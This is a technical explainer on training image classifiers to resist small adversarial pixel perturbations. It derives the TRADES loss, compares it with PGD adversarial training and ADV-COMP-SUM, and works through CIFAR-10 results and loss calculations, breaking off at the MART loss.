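# TRADES and adversarial weight perturbation: clean accuracy, robust accuracy and training cost

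## Adversarial examples and adversarial training

TRADES and adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) are two methods for training image classifiers to stay accurate when someone makes small changes to an image to cause errors. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, introduced TRADES, a training loss with one term for accuracy on ordinary images and another for stability under such changes. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) introduced AWP, which makes harmful changes to the network's weights as well as to the images during training. Both methods build on an older procedure, adversarial training, and researchers usually judge them against it.

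An image classifier of this kind is a neural network that maps pixel values to a class, such as "cat". Its weights are the millions of adjustable numbers that determine the output. Training is supervised, meaning that each training image has a label giving its correct class. The training procedure adjusts the weights until the outputs match the labels.

An adversarial example is an image altered so slightly that a person still sees the same object, but a network misclassifies it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change that would alter a network's answer, and found one that was hard to see for every network and every image they tried. Random noise does far less harm. In a test on handwritten digits, a network still classified about half correctly when noise made them hardly readable, but it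 classified none of the adversarial versions correctly, even though a person can read them easily.

### What the attacker may do

A claim of robustness means little without a threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows and may change. Here the attacker knows everything about the network, including its weights, and may add any perturbation δ to an image x as long as $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$. The ℓ∞ norm, the usual measure of a perturbation's size, is the largest change to any single pixel value. The standard cap for the small images in this literature is ε = 8/255.

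The fraction comes from the way computers store images. Each colour value is a whole number from 0 to 255, which software commonly divides by 255 before passing it to the network. If a pixel's red value is 120 (0.471 after the division), the attacker may set it anywhere from 112 to 128 (0.439 to 0.502). A red value of 3 may rise to 11 but can fall only to 0, because an attacked image must still be a valid image. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes both this constraint and the limit on the size of the change.

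The cap ε applies to each pixel value separately, so an attacker may change all 3,072 values in a 32×32 colour image at once. Nobody would notice a change of eight levels out of 255 in a single red value, but *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) showed why changes this small are enough for an attack when they are combined. Suppose a unit multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the products. If the attacker raises every value that has a positive weight by ε and lowers every value that has a negative weight by ε, the sum shifts by ε times the average size of a weight times the number of values. With ε = 8/255 (about 0.031) and weights of average size 0.01, the shift is 8/255 × 0.01 × 3,072, or about 0.96. Random noise mostly cancels out in the same sum. Deep networks are not linear, but they behave linearly enough over such short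 distances for the attack to work on them.

Clean accuracy, also called natural or standard accuracy, is the share of unmodified test images that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy, strictly defined, is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly under every perturbation the threat model allows. Robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, because the allowed perturbations include leaving the image unchanged.

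Nobody can compute robust accuracy exactly for a network of useful size. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) explains that the problem is NP-hard even for a network with one layer. Researchers instead run an attack and count the images that the model still classifies correctly. An attack can miss a perturbation that would have worked, so the count is an upper bound on the true figure, and a weak attack makes a model look better than it is. Reports of robust accuracy should therefore state the attack and ε. AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, is the common choice for comparing models.

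The threat model is also narrow. Croce and colleagues take their limit on perturbation size from earlier work, where researchers set it low enough that the true class should not change. They call robustness to such small changes necessary but not sufficient. A model that withstands perturbations of up to ε = 8/255 may still misclassify a rotated image.

### The images and the networks

Most of the evidence on TRADES and AWP comes from CIFAR-10. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes 60,000 colour images of 32×32 pixels in ten classes, such as airplanes, frogs and trucks, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. The binary files store each image as one byte for the label and 3,072 for the pixels. CIFAR-100 has the same size and split but 100 classes, so it has 500 training images per class instead of 5,000. SVHN contains 32×32 images of house-number digits from Google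 Street View. TensorFlow's catalogue lists 73,257 of them for training, 26,032 for testing and another 531,131 as extra images.

Two residual networks recur. In a residual network, each block of layers computes a correction and adds it to the block's input, which gives information a direct path from one end of the network to the other. PreAct ResNet-18 is the smaller of the two, with 18 layers. He, Zhang and colleagues (2016) introduced the "PreAct" design in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*. They moved the normalisation and the nonlinear step of each layer in front of its weights, which made very deep networks easier to train in their tests.

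The large network is WRN-34-10. In *Wide Residual Networks*, Zagoruyko and Komodakis (2016) found that widening a residual network improved accuracy more efficiently than adding layers. In their notation, WRN-34-10 has 34 convolutional layers and ten times the standard width, so its three groups of blocks have 160, 320 and 640 filters. The number of weights grows with the square of the width, and even their WRN-28-10, which has six fewer layers, has 36.5 million.

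Network size matters more in adversarial training than in ordinary training. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) found that a small network could learn to classify clean digits well, but could end up giving every image the same class when trained against a strong attack. The decision boundary has to bend more in adversarial training because it must keep a whole box of images around each training image on the correct side.

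### Softmax, cross-entropy and KL divergence

A classifier's last layer produces one score per class. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Suppose a photograph of a cat gets scores of 2.0 for cat, 1.0 for dog and 0.1 for frog. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.11, which add up to 11.21, so the probabilities are 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10.

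Cross-entropy measures how badly that output fits the label. When there is a single correct class, it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network assigns to that class. For the cat photograph it is −ln 0.66, or about 0.42. If the label were "dog", it would be −ln 0.24, or about 1.43. Cross-entropy is zero when the network puts all its probability on the correct class. Ordinary training lowers the average cross-entropy over the training images.

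KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) compares two sets of probabilities with each other:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_k P_k \ln \frac{P_k}{Q_k}$$

Let P be the clean output above and Q the output after an attack, with 0.40 for cat, 0.50 for dog and 0.10 for frog. The cat term is 0.66 × ln(0.66/0.40) = 0.33, the dog term is 0.24 × ln(0.24/0.50) = −0.18, and the frog term is zero, for a sum of about 0.15. Swapping P and Q gives about 0.17, so the order matters. TRADES relies on the fact that the formula doesn't use the label, so KL divergence measures how much the attack changed the prediction whether or not the clean prediction was right.

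### From one step to many

To attack an image, one needs to know which way to push each pixel value. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image supplies this, and a network computes it with the same machinery it uses in training. Goodfellow and colleagues kept only the sign of each entry and took one full-sized step, in what they called the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(w, x, y)\big)$$

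Here w stands for the weights, y for the label and L for the loss, normally cross-entropy. The attack moves every pixel value up or down by exactly ε. On handwritten digits with a large ε of 0.25, one network misclassified 89.4% of the attacked images, and its average confidence on them was 97.6%.

A single step follows the slope at the starting point and takes no account of how the slope changes along the way. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several shorter steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

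$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(w, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

The step size is α, and Π is the projection. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the projection clips each value to within ε of the original. PGD-K is the attack with K steps.

In the earlier example, the red value is 120, with ε = 8 and α = 2 on the 0–255 scale. The attack begins at a random point inside the box, say 123. If the gradient is positive, the first step raises the value to 125 and the second to 127. The third would reach 129, so the projection brings it back to 128. The other 3,071 values have also been changing, so the gradient for this one may now have the opposite sign, in which case the next step lowers it to 126. FGSM would have moved the value from 120 to 128 in a single step.

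Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around the same image and found that the runs ended in many different places but with very similar losses. They settled on PGD because they conjectured from this result that a network that resists it will resist any other attack that uses only gradients. The evidence is experimental, and they allowed that there might be isolated points with much higher loss that PGD does not find.

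### PGD adversarial training

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal as a minimum over weights of a maximum over perturbations:

$$\min_{w}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(w, x+\delta, y) \Big]$$

The inner maximization is the attacker's problem, which PGD solves approximately, and the outer minimization is the trainer's. For each batch of images, the trainer runs PGD on every image against the current weights, then updates the weights to lower the cross-entropy between the model's outputs on the attacked images and the true labels. The attack steps make training several times slower than usual.

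Such an update treats the attack as fixed while the weights change, so it does not obviously lower the worst-case loss. Danskin's theorem justifies the update for smooth functions and exact maxima. Neither condition holds for these networks, so the support is again experimental, based on a steady fall in the loss on attacked training images.

The robustness of an adversarially trained network depends heavily on the strength of the inner attack. On digits, Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM training to cut the error on FGSM images from 89.4% to 17.9%. However, Mądry and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, a network could learn to classify the narrow set of images FGSM produces and still have no robustness to PGD. They therefore trained their wide network with PGD-7, at a step size of 2/255, and tested it with several attacks at the same ε.

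| Test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unmodified | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 56.1% |
| PGD-7 | 50.0% |
| PGD-20 | 45.8% |

The model is the same in every row. A reader who saw only the FGSM figure would overrate it by ten points.

### Lost clean accuracy and the gap between training and test

The same wide network reached 95.2% clean accuracy after ordinary training, so adversarial training cost it about eight points on images that nobody had touched. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, found that with full training sets the loss grows as the training attack gets stronger. (With very few training images the effect can reverse, most clearly on digits, where the attacked images act as useful extra data.)

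Tsipras and colleagues also built an artificial task in which clean and robust accuracy necessarily conflict. One feature of each input agrees with the label 95% of the time and is too large for the attacker to flip. Many other features are each weakly correlated with the label, and their average almost always predicts it correctly, but a perturbation of small size ε can reverse all of these correlations. A classifier that reaches 99% clean accuracy must rely on the weak features, and they proved that its robust accuracy cannot then exceed 19%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature gets 95% clean and robust accuracy. The proof covers only this task, and whether CIFAR-10 resembles it is an open question, but it shows that more data or better optimisation do not always remove the conflict. TRADES keeps the trade-off and lets the trainer adjust it with a parameter, β.

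The other problem is that robustness on the training images carries over poorly to new ones. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 until it withstood PGD on nearly all of its training images. On test images its robust accuracy was 47%, about 50 points lower, while its clean accuracy was 87%. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* reports a similar gap for the smaller PreAct ResNet-18, whose robust accuracy under PGD-10 after 200 passes through the data was 84% in training and 43% in testing. With ordinary training, the corresponding gap in clean accuracy stays below ten points. Part of the robust gap opens late in training, an effect that Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) named robust overfitting in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*.

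Schmidt and colleagues suspected a shortage of training data. In a simple model with two bell-shaped clouds of points, one example can be enough to learn a classifier with 1% clean error, but the number needed for robustness at a fixed ε grows roughly with the square root of the number of input values, whatever the learning algorithm. This need for extra examples depends on the kind of data. In a second model with black-or-white inputs, thresholding the inputs removed it, which fits the small gap they saw on handwritten digits. Thresholding doesn't solve the problem for CIFAR images, and the training set has only 50,000 of them. AWP tries to narrow the gap by changing how the network learns from those images, without adding more.

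## How the TRADES loss is derived

PGD adversarial training lowers the loss on attacked images but has no setting for how much clean accuracy to give up. Zhang and colleagues derived one by splitting a model's errors under attack into two kinds and bounding each kind with a smooth function. Their derivation covers two classes, labelled −1 and +1, so the network needs only one output, a score f(X) whose sign gives the predicted class. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the score is zero.

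### Natural error and boundary error

The natural error is one minus the clean accuracy, and the robust error is one minus the robust accuracy. The boundary error is the share of images that the model classifies correctly but that lie within ε of the decision boundary. The three are related by a simple sum:

$$R_{\text{rob}}(f) = R_{\text{nat}}(f) + R_{\text{bdy}}(f)$$

Robust error is the sum of two errors that don't overlap. Natural error is the share of images the model already gets wrong, and boundary error is the share it gets right but an attacker can move across the decision boundary. The wide network that Mądry and colleagues trained had 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% robust accuracy under PGD-20, so its natural error was 12.7% and its boundary error was at least 41.5%.

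Zhang and colleagues used a small artificial problem to show that the two parts can conflict. Inputs are spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1, and the true class alternates in stripes of width ε. With ε = 0.1, inputs below 0.1 are negative and inputs between 0.1 and 0.2 are positive. The Bayes classifier, which picks the likelier class at every point, classifies every input correctly. But no input is more than ε from the edge of its stripe, so an attacker who can move inputs by up to ε can flip every prediction. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong on half the inputs, but an attacker cannot make it worse because it has no decision boundary.

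| Classifier | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Always positive | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

The artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues relied on a feature that was sometimes wrong. In the striped example, clean and robust accuracy conflict even though every label is certain and the classifier may have any shape. The example is extreme because a perturbation of size ε can change an input's true class, which the cap of 8/255 is meant to rule out on CIFAR-10. It proves that a trade-off can exist, but it is weak evidence about why real image classifiers lose clean accuracy.

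### Surrogates and calibration

Both kinds of error are averages of the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. Minimising it is NP-hard in general, even with no attacker. Gradient descent doesn't help, because a small change to the weights usually leaves the number of mistakes unchanged. Training therefore minimises a surrogate loss φ of the margin f(X)Y, which is positive when the prediction is correct. Examples are the hinge loss, φ(α) = max(1 − α, 0), and the logistic loss, φ(α) = log₂(1 + e^(−α)), which is two-class cross-entropy with base-2 logarithms instead of natural ones.

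A surrogate loss is useful only if minimising it also leads to the right predictions. Zhang and colleagues therefore require it to be classification-calibrated, which means that whenever one class is more likely than the other, the lowest expected loss attainable with the wrong sign is strictly higher than the lowest attainable overall. Suppose an input is positive 80% of the time. The lowest expected hinge loss is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, at a score of 1. If the score must be zero or negative, the lowest is 1, at a score of zero. The difference of 0.6 pushes training towards the right sign.

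A function ψ records how large this difference is for a given imbalance between the classes. (Strictly, ψ is the largest convex function that never exceeds it.) For the hinge loss, ψ(θ) = θ, where θ is the probability of the likelier class minus that of the other, here 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe had shown in 2006 that ψ converts a statement about the surrogate into one about mistakes:

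$$R_{\text{nat}}(f) - R^*_{\text{nat}} \le \psi^{-1}\big(R_\phi(f) - R^*_\phi\big)$$

Here $R_\phi(f)$ is the average surrogate loss, and a star marks the lowest value any classifier can reach. If a model's average hinge loss is 0.03 above the minimum, its natural error is at most three percentage points above the minimum. For the exponential loss, φ(α) = e^(−α), ψ(θ) = 1 − √(1 − θ²), so the same excess of 0.03 guarantees only that the natural error is at most 24 points above the minimum.

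### The upper bound

Theorem 3.1 of Zhang and colleagues adds a bound on the boundary error:

$$R_{\text{rob}}(f) - R^*_{\text{nat}} \le \psi^{-1}\big(R_\phi(f) - R^*_\phi\big) + \mathbb{E}\max_{\|X'-X\|\le\epsilon} \phi\big(f(X')f(X)/\lambda\big)$$

The bound holds for every data distribution, every classifier and every λ > 0, provided that the surrogate loss φ is calibrated, never negative and at least 1 at zero.

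The last term, the robustness term, is an upper bound on the boundary error. Dropping the boundary error's condition that the image be correctly classified can only enlarge it, and gives the share of images for which some X′ within ε has a score of the opposite sign. For such an X′, f(X′)f(X) is negative, and the usual surrogates are at least 1 for negative arguments. The surrogate is still at least zero when the signs agree, so its average is at least as large as the share of images that an attacker can flip.

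Suppose a model gives a clean image a score of 2, and the surrogate is the hinge loss with λ = 1. If the attacker can lower the score to −0.5, the product of the two scores is −1 and the surrogate is 2, although this counts as only one mistake. If the attacker can only lower the score to 0.1, the prediction doesn't change, but the surrogate is still 0.8. Reducing λ to 0.2 lowers this second value to 0 but raises the first from 2 to 6. The looseness of the bound depends on λ, and the best λ depends on the data.

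The robustness term does not contain the label Y, so a trainer can also compute it on unlabelled images. The left-hand side measures robust error relative to the lowest possible *natural* error, not the lowest possible robust error. In the striped example, the lowest natural error is zero but every classifier has a robust error of at least 1/2, so the left-hand side is also at least 1/2. The theorem gives an upper bound on robust error but does not show how close a model is to the best robust error attainable.

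### How tight the bound is

Zhang and colleagues describe their bound as the tightest possible that holds uniformly over all distributions and classifiers. They support this with Theorem 3.2, which applies to surrogate losses that tend to zero at large positive margins. For any target value of $R_{\text{rob}} - R^*_{\text{nat}}$, they construct a distribution, a classifier and a λ that make the two sides of the bound nearly equal.

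The construction puts all the probability on two points where "positive" is at least as likely as "negative", and uses a classifier that gives a negative score everywhere. This classifier has no decision boundary, so its boundary error is zero, and a small enough λ makes the robustness term vanish as well. The bound is tight here because of the natural error alone. It cannot be improved for all distributions, but the proof does not show how loose the robustness term is when boundary error makes up most of the robust error, as it does on CIFAR-10.

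They also measured the gap between the two sides of the bound on real data, using handwritten 1s and 3s from MNIST. They trained a small convolutional network with the hinge loss at ε = 0.1 and estimated the worst-case images with 20 steps of PGD. For λ between 2 and 5, the two sides differed by 0.0059 to 0.0068, which they took as confirmation that the bound is tight.

Those gaps are small mainly because the robust error is small. Robust accuracy was between 99.34% and 99.43%, so the robust error was only 0.0057 to 0.0066, and the bound was roughly twice that. A harder task would have been a better test, because if the same ratio held for a CIFAR-10 network with a robust error above 50%, the bound would exceed 1 and rule out no possible error rate.

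### From the bound to a trainable loss

The loss that Zhang and colleagues propose for real networks is

$$\min_f\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\, L\big(f(X), Y\big) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\|X'-X\|\le\epsilon} L\big(f(X), f(X')\big) \Big]$$

where f(X) is now a full set of class probabilities and L is cross-entropy. Later papers write β for 1/λ. In the striped example, Zhang and colleagues say, a very large λ leads to the Bayes classifier and a λ near zero to the constant one. Several things changed on the way from the theorem to this formula:

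- The function ψ⁻¹ is gone. Zhang and colleagues dropped it to keep the implementation simple, and they rely on λ to make up for it approximately.
- In the theorem λ sits inside the surrogate, where any positive value gives a valid bound. In the loss it divides the whole robustness term, so a large λ can push that term below the boundary error.
- There are now many classes, while the proofs cover two. Zhang and colleagues chose cross-entropy because it is calibrated for many classes in the ordinary, non-adversarial sense.
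- PGD only approximates the inner maximum, so the computed term may fall short of the boundary error for this reason too.
- Training averages over a finite set of images. The theorems concern the whole distribution, and Zhang and colleagues left the extension to samples for later work.

The last point matters a good deal in practice, given the gap between robust accuracy in training and in testing.

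Two older objectives resemble the TRADES loss. PGD adversarial training compares the prediction on the attacked input with the label, whereas the robustness term of TRADES compares it with the prediction on the clean input. Adversarial logit pairing, which Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow proposed in 2018, also pulls the clean and attacked outputs together. But it measures their distance with a Euclidean norm, for which there is no comparable bound, and it uses the label to generate the attack.

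### Cross-entropy or KL divergence

In later practice the robustness term is usually a KL divergence. *SORA* (2026), a paper on fast adversarial training, gives TRADES in this form with β = 6. For a clean prediction P and an attacked prediction Q, the two versions differ by the entropy of P, a measure of how undecided the clean prediction is:

$$-\sum_k P_k \ln Q_k \;=\; -\sum_k P_k \ln P_k \;+\; \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)$$

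For the cat photograph in the previous section, P was 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10, and Q was 0.40, 0.50 and 0.10. The entropy of P is 0.85 and the KL divergence is 0.15, so the cross-entropy is 1.00.

The cross-entropy and KL versions of the robustness term differ by the entropy of the clean prediction. An attacker cannot change that entropy, so both versions have the same worst-case image, but their weight updates differ. With cross-entropy, the network can lower the term by becoming more confident on clean images, even where the attack has no effect. With KL divergence, an image contributes nothing to the term if the attack does not change its prediction.

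The argument behind the robustness term in Theorem 3.1 does not carry over to the KL version, which trainers commonly use. If an attack changes the top class, the attacked prediction gives the original top class a probability of at most one half, so the cross-entropy is at least ln 2, or about 0.69, for any number of classes. The cross-entropy term therefore still bounds, up to a constant factor, the share of images that an attacker can flip. KL divergence can be close to zero even when the class changes. For example, if a prediction goes from 51% cat and 49% dog to 49% cat and 51% dog, the KL divergence is 0.0008.

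### Criticism from consistency theory

Zhang and colleagues apply calibration to ordinary mistakes. Learning theorists have since studied it for mistakes under attack, which the adversarial 0-1 loss measures. A surrogate loss is consistent if, for every data distribution, driving it to its lowest possible value also drives the robust error to its lowest possible value. Calibration is the corresponding condition at a single input. Consistency concerns only what happens as the surrogate loss approaches its minimum. As *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) points out, it does not imply that the model with the lower surrogate loss has the lower error.

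When opposite classes lie within ε of each other, the right-hand side of the bound in Theorem 3.1 cannot reach zero, and the classifier that minimizes it does not necessarily have the smallest robust error.

Most of the results concern the form of loss used in PGD adversarial training, which is the largest value of φ(f(X′)Y) within ε. These results are largely negative. Bao, Scott and Sugiyama (2020), in *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification*, proved that no convex surrogate is calibrated for the adversarial 0-1 loss with linear models. They later corrected their definition of calibration, and the result still held. When both classes are about equally likely, a convex loss favours scores near zero, where an attacker can change their sign. *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* (2021) extends the result to neural networks, and *Towards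 Consistency in Adversarial Classification* (2022) also rules out the ordinary sigmoid and ramp losses, which are not convex.

Frank and Niles-Weed (2023), in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*, found an exact test for two classes. A surrogate in this form is consistent if and only if, at even odds, some score has a lower expected loss than a score of zero:

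$$\inf_\alpha \tfrac12\big(\phi(\alpha)+\phi(-\alpha)\big) < \phi(0)$$

The hinge loss fails because, at even odds, its expected loss is 1 at a score of zero and no lower at any other score. Capping the loss at 1 makes it pass, since a score of 1 then gives an expected loss of 0.5. This capped version is the ρ-margin loss with ρ = 1. A sigmoid shifted to the right also passes.

They adapted their counterexample for convex losses from earlier work. Both classes have the same distribution over a ball, and the attacker can move any point to any other. A classifier scores +1/n at the centre and −1/n everywhere else. As n grows, its surrogate loss approaches the minimum, but its robust error stays at 1 because the attacker can always move an input to a point where the score has the wrong sign. A constant classifier has a robust error of only 1/2.

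Real images are not like this, and some theoretical results cover more favorable distributions. Bao and colleagues showed that convex losses can be calibrated if one class is much more likely than the other at every input. Frank (2024), in *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, proved that, under reasonable assumptions, a convex loss is consistent for a given distribution exactly when the classifier with the lowest robust error is in a certain sense unique. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) defines two optimal classifiers as the same if every classifier between them is also optimal. The striped example fails this condition because "always positive" and "always negative" are both optimal, but the Bayes classifier, which lies between them, has a robust error of 1. It is unknown whether CIFAR-10 satisfies the condition.

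None of this covers TRADES directly, because TRADES has two terms. *Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions and Algorithms for Adversarial Robustness* (Awasthi, Mao and colleagues, 2023) proved that the cross-entropy version of the TRADES loss is not in general H-consistent, where H is the set of functions that a given type of model can represent. The loss can fail even in realizable problems, where some function in H makes no mistakes under attack, so clean labels alone do not make it consistent. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) attributes the lack of calibration to the approximated divergence term and proposes BETA, a method that has no such term. With early stopping, BETA performed about as well as ordinary adversarial training.

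### H-consistency bounds and ADV-COMP-SUM

H-consistency still describes only a limit that no training run reaches. An H-consistency bound is stronger. For every model h in H, it limits the gap between h's robust error and the lowest robust error in H, given the corresponding gap for the surrogate loss. It therefore applies to trained networks, although it includes correction terms that vanish only under further conditions. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (Zhong, 2025) shows that, under mild assumptions, convex losses of the form used in PGD adversarial training have no useful bound of this kind.

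Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Cross-Entropy Loss Functions*, used such bounds to design an alternative to TRADES called ADV-COMP-SUM. Like the TRADES loss, it has one term for the clean image and one for the largest change that an attacker can cause. It measures this change in the gaps between the score of the correct class and the scores of the other classes, whereas TRADES compares probabilities. However, their bound for ADV-COMP-SUM subtracts the lowest value of a different loss, a non-convex margin loss that is never greater than ADV-COMP-SUM. Training ADV-COMP-SUM to its own minimum therefore need not bring the bound to zero, and Theorem 3.1 has a similar mismatch.

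The comparison uses a strong TRADES recipe that Gowal and colleagues published in 2020, with 400 epochs, PGD-10 in training and no extra images. The figures below are averages over three runs, and the attack is AutoAttack at ε = 8/255.

| Data and network | Clean, TRADES | Clean, ADV-COMP-SUM | AutoAttack, TRADES | AutoAttack, ADV-COMP-SUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 84.33% | 84.50% | 55.19% | 55.79% |
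| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-20 | 85.21% | 85.59% | 56.70% | 57.41% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-70-16 | 85.34% | 86.16% | 57.05% | 57.77% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-70-16 | 60.56% | 63.10% | 29.93% | 31.05% |
| SVHN, WRN-34-20 | 93.03% | 93.98% | 57.84% | 58.13% |

ADV-COMP-SUM scores higher in every row and uses similar compute per pass. On WRN-28-10, the 0.17-point difference in clean accuracy is within the variation between runs (standard deviations 0.18 and 0.33). The 0.60-point difference under AutoAttack looks real (standard deviations 0.23 and 0.06). The largest gain is 2.5 points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-100.

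TRADES lacks a consistency guarantee, and its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is somewhat more than half a point lower than that of the loss that has one. The difference is modest, and the guarantee may not be the cause, since the two losses also measure the attacker's effect differently. Mao and colleagues report another result that is evidence against ranking losses by their bounds alone. In ordinary training without attacks, the bound for mean absolute error shrinks faster than the one for cross-entropy as the surrogate loss approaches its minimum, although its constant grows with the number of classes. On CIFAR-100, training with mean absolute error reached 9% accuracy, against 71% for cross-entropy, partly because mean absolute error is hard to optimise.

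## Running a TRADES training step

The training loop that Zhang, Yu and colleagues published with their TRADES paper differs from a standard one only in using a function named trades_loss instead of the usual cross-entropy. The function generates adversarial versions of the images, computes both terms of the loss and returns their sum. The optimiser then updates the weights as usual.

### From clean image to attacked image

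A step starts with a batch of images with pixel values between 0 and 1. The network computes class probabilities for the unmodified images, and the attack holds these probabilities fixed. For each image x, the attack searches within ε of x for a point x′ that maximizes the KL divergence between the clean prediction and the prediction at x′.

The attack can't start at x, because the gradient there is zero. The two predictions are the same at x, so the KL divergence is zero, its lowest possible value, and gradient steps would leave the image unchanged. Zhang and colleagues therefore add Gaussian noise multiplied by 0.001 to every pixel value, which typically moves it by about a quarter of one level on the 0–255 scale. This is enough because the attack uses only the sign of the gradient, so even a tiny gradient produces a full-sized step. The noise also affects the attack's direction. Very close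 to x, the KL divergence rises about equally in opposite directions, so reversing the noise would roughly reverse the first step.

The attack then repeats the following update K times:

$$x'^{\,t+1} = \Pi\big(x'^{\,t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_{x'}\mathrm{KL}(f(x)\,\|\,f(x'^{\,t}))\big)$$

This is the PGD update with the same projection Π but with KL divergence in place of cross-entropy. The version in the attack library Torchattacks runs without labels. With the original settings, α = 0.007 and ε = 0.031, a value that keeps moving in one direction reaches the ε limit on the fifth step.

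### The loss and the update

Let P be the clean probabilities, Q the probabilities after the attack and y the true class. In the KL version, the loss for one image is

$$-\ln P_y + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)$$

Suppose the network gives these probabilities for a photograph of a cat:

| Class | Clean (P) | Attacked (Q) |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Dog | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Frog | 0.05 | 0.10 |

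The cross-entropy is −ln 0.80 = 0.223. The KL divergence is 0.80 × ln(0.80/0.30) + 0.15 × ln(0.15/0.60) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.10) = 0.542. The total loss is 0.223 + 0.542 = 0.765 at β = 1 and 0.223 + 6 × 0.542 = 3.475 at β = 6. The robustness term is 71% of the loss at β = 1 and 94% at β = 6.

The update holds the attacked image fixed, but the clean and attacked predictions both depend on the weights. *$\ell_\infty$-Robustness and Beyond* (2021) shows that the gradient of the robustness term is the sum of two parts, each computed with one prediction held fixed. One part moves the attacked prediction towards the clean one, and the other moves the clean prediction towards the attacked one.

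In the example, the derivative of the KL divergence with respect to the attacked cat score is 0.30 − 0.80 = −0.50, so the update pushes that score up. With respect to the clean cat score, the derivative is +0.35 for the KL divergence and −0.20 for the cross-entropy. With the KL divergence weighted by β, the sum is positive even at β = 1, so the update pushes the clean cat score down. At β = 6 the sum is +1.91. The two scores do not change independently, since the same weights produce both, but the signs show how the robustness term can lower confidence on clean images.

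This conflict is weaker at the start of training. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) found that clean cross-entropy dominates the TRADES gradient in the first epochs (passes through the training images). A new network gives nearly the same output for every image, so an attack can barely change it.

### How PGD adversarial training differs

PGD adversarial training uses the true label in both the attack and the loss, and its loss has no term for the clean image. If its attack on the cat photograph produced the same probabilities Q, the loss would be −ln 0.30 = 1.204, whether the model gave the clean photograph a cat probability of 0.80 or 0.40.

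An attack can also increase the KL divergence without bringing the image closer to misclassification. Suppose it changes the cat prediction to 0.98 cat, 0.015 dog and 0.005 frog. The network now assigns a higher probability to the right answer, but the KL divergence is 0.30 and TRADES penalises the change. *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (2026) changes the attack to maximise the sum of the KL divergence and the cross-entropy against the true label, which steers it towards misclassification.

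### Images the model already misclassifies

The robustness term of TRADES also applies to images that the model misclassifies without any attack, so training pushes the model to keep its prediction stable even when that prediction is wrong.

Suppose the network scores another cat photograph as 0.20 cat, 0.70 dog and 0.10 frog. The attack may happen to change the scores to 0.60 cat, 0.30 dog and 0.10 frog, which makes the prediction correct. The robustness term then lowers the cat score on the attacked image, making that prediction worse. But it also raises the cat score on the clean image, as does the cross-entropy, so the update is partly helpful.

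Dong, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2022), in *The Enemy of My Enemy is My Friend*, argue that matching the adversarial prediction to the clean one can harm robustness when the clean prediction is wrong. They split test images into halves by how well an adversarially trained model classified the clean versions, and found that accuracy on the worse half fell faster as attacks grew stronger. This shows which images are fragile, but doesn't show that the matching made them fragile. Their method replaces the clean prediction with the prediction on an "inverse adversarial" image, which they make by perturbing the original to lower its loss. To save computation, all images of a class share one perturbation.

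MART takes another route. Zou, Wang and colleagues, in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, start from the observation that adversarial examples are defined only for images that the model classifies correctly. Their loss treats the other images differently:

$$-\ln Q_y - \ln\big(1-\max_{k\neq y} Q_k\big) + \lambda\,(1-P_y)\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)$$

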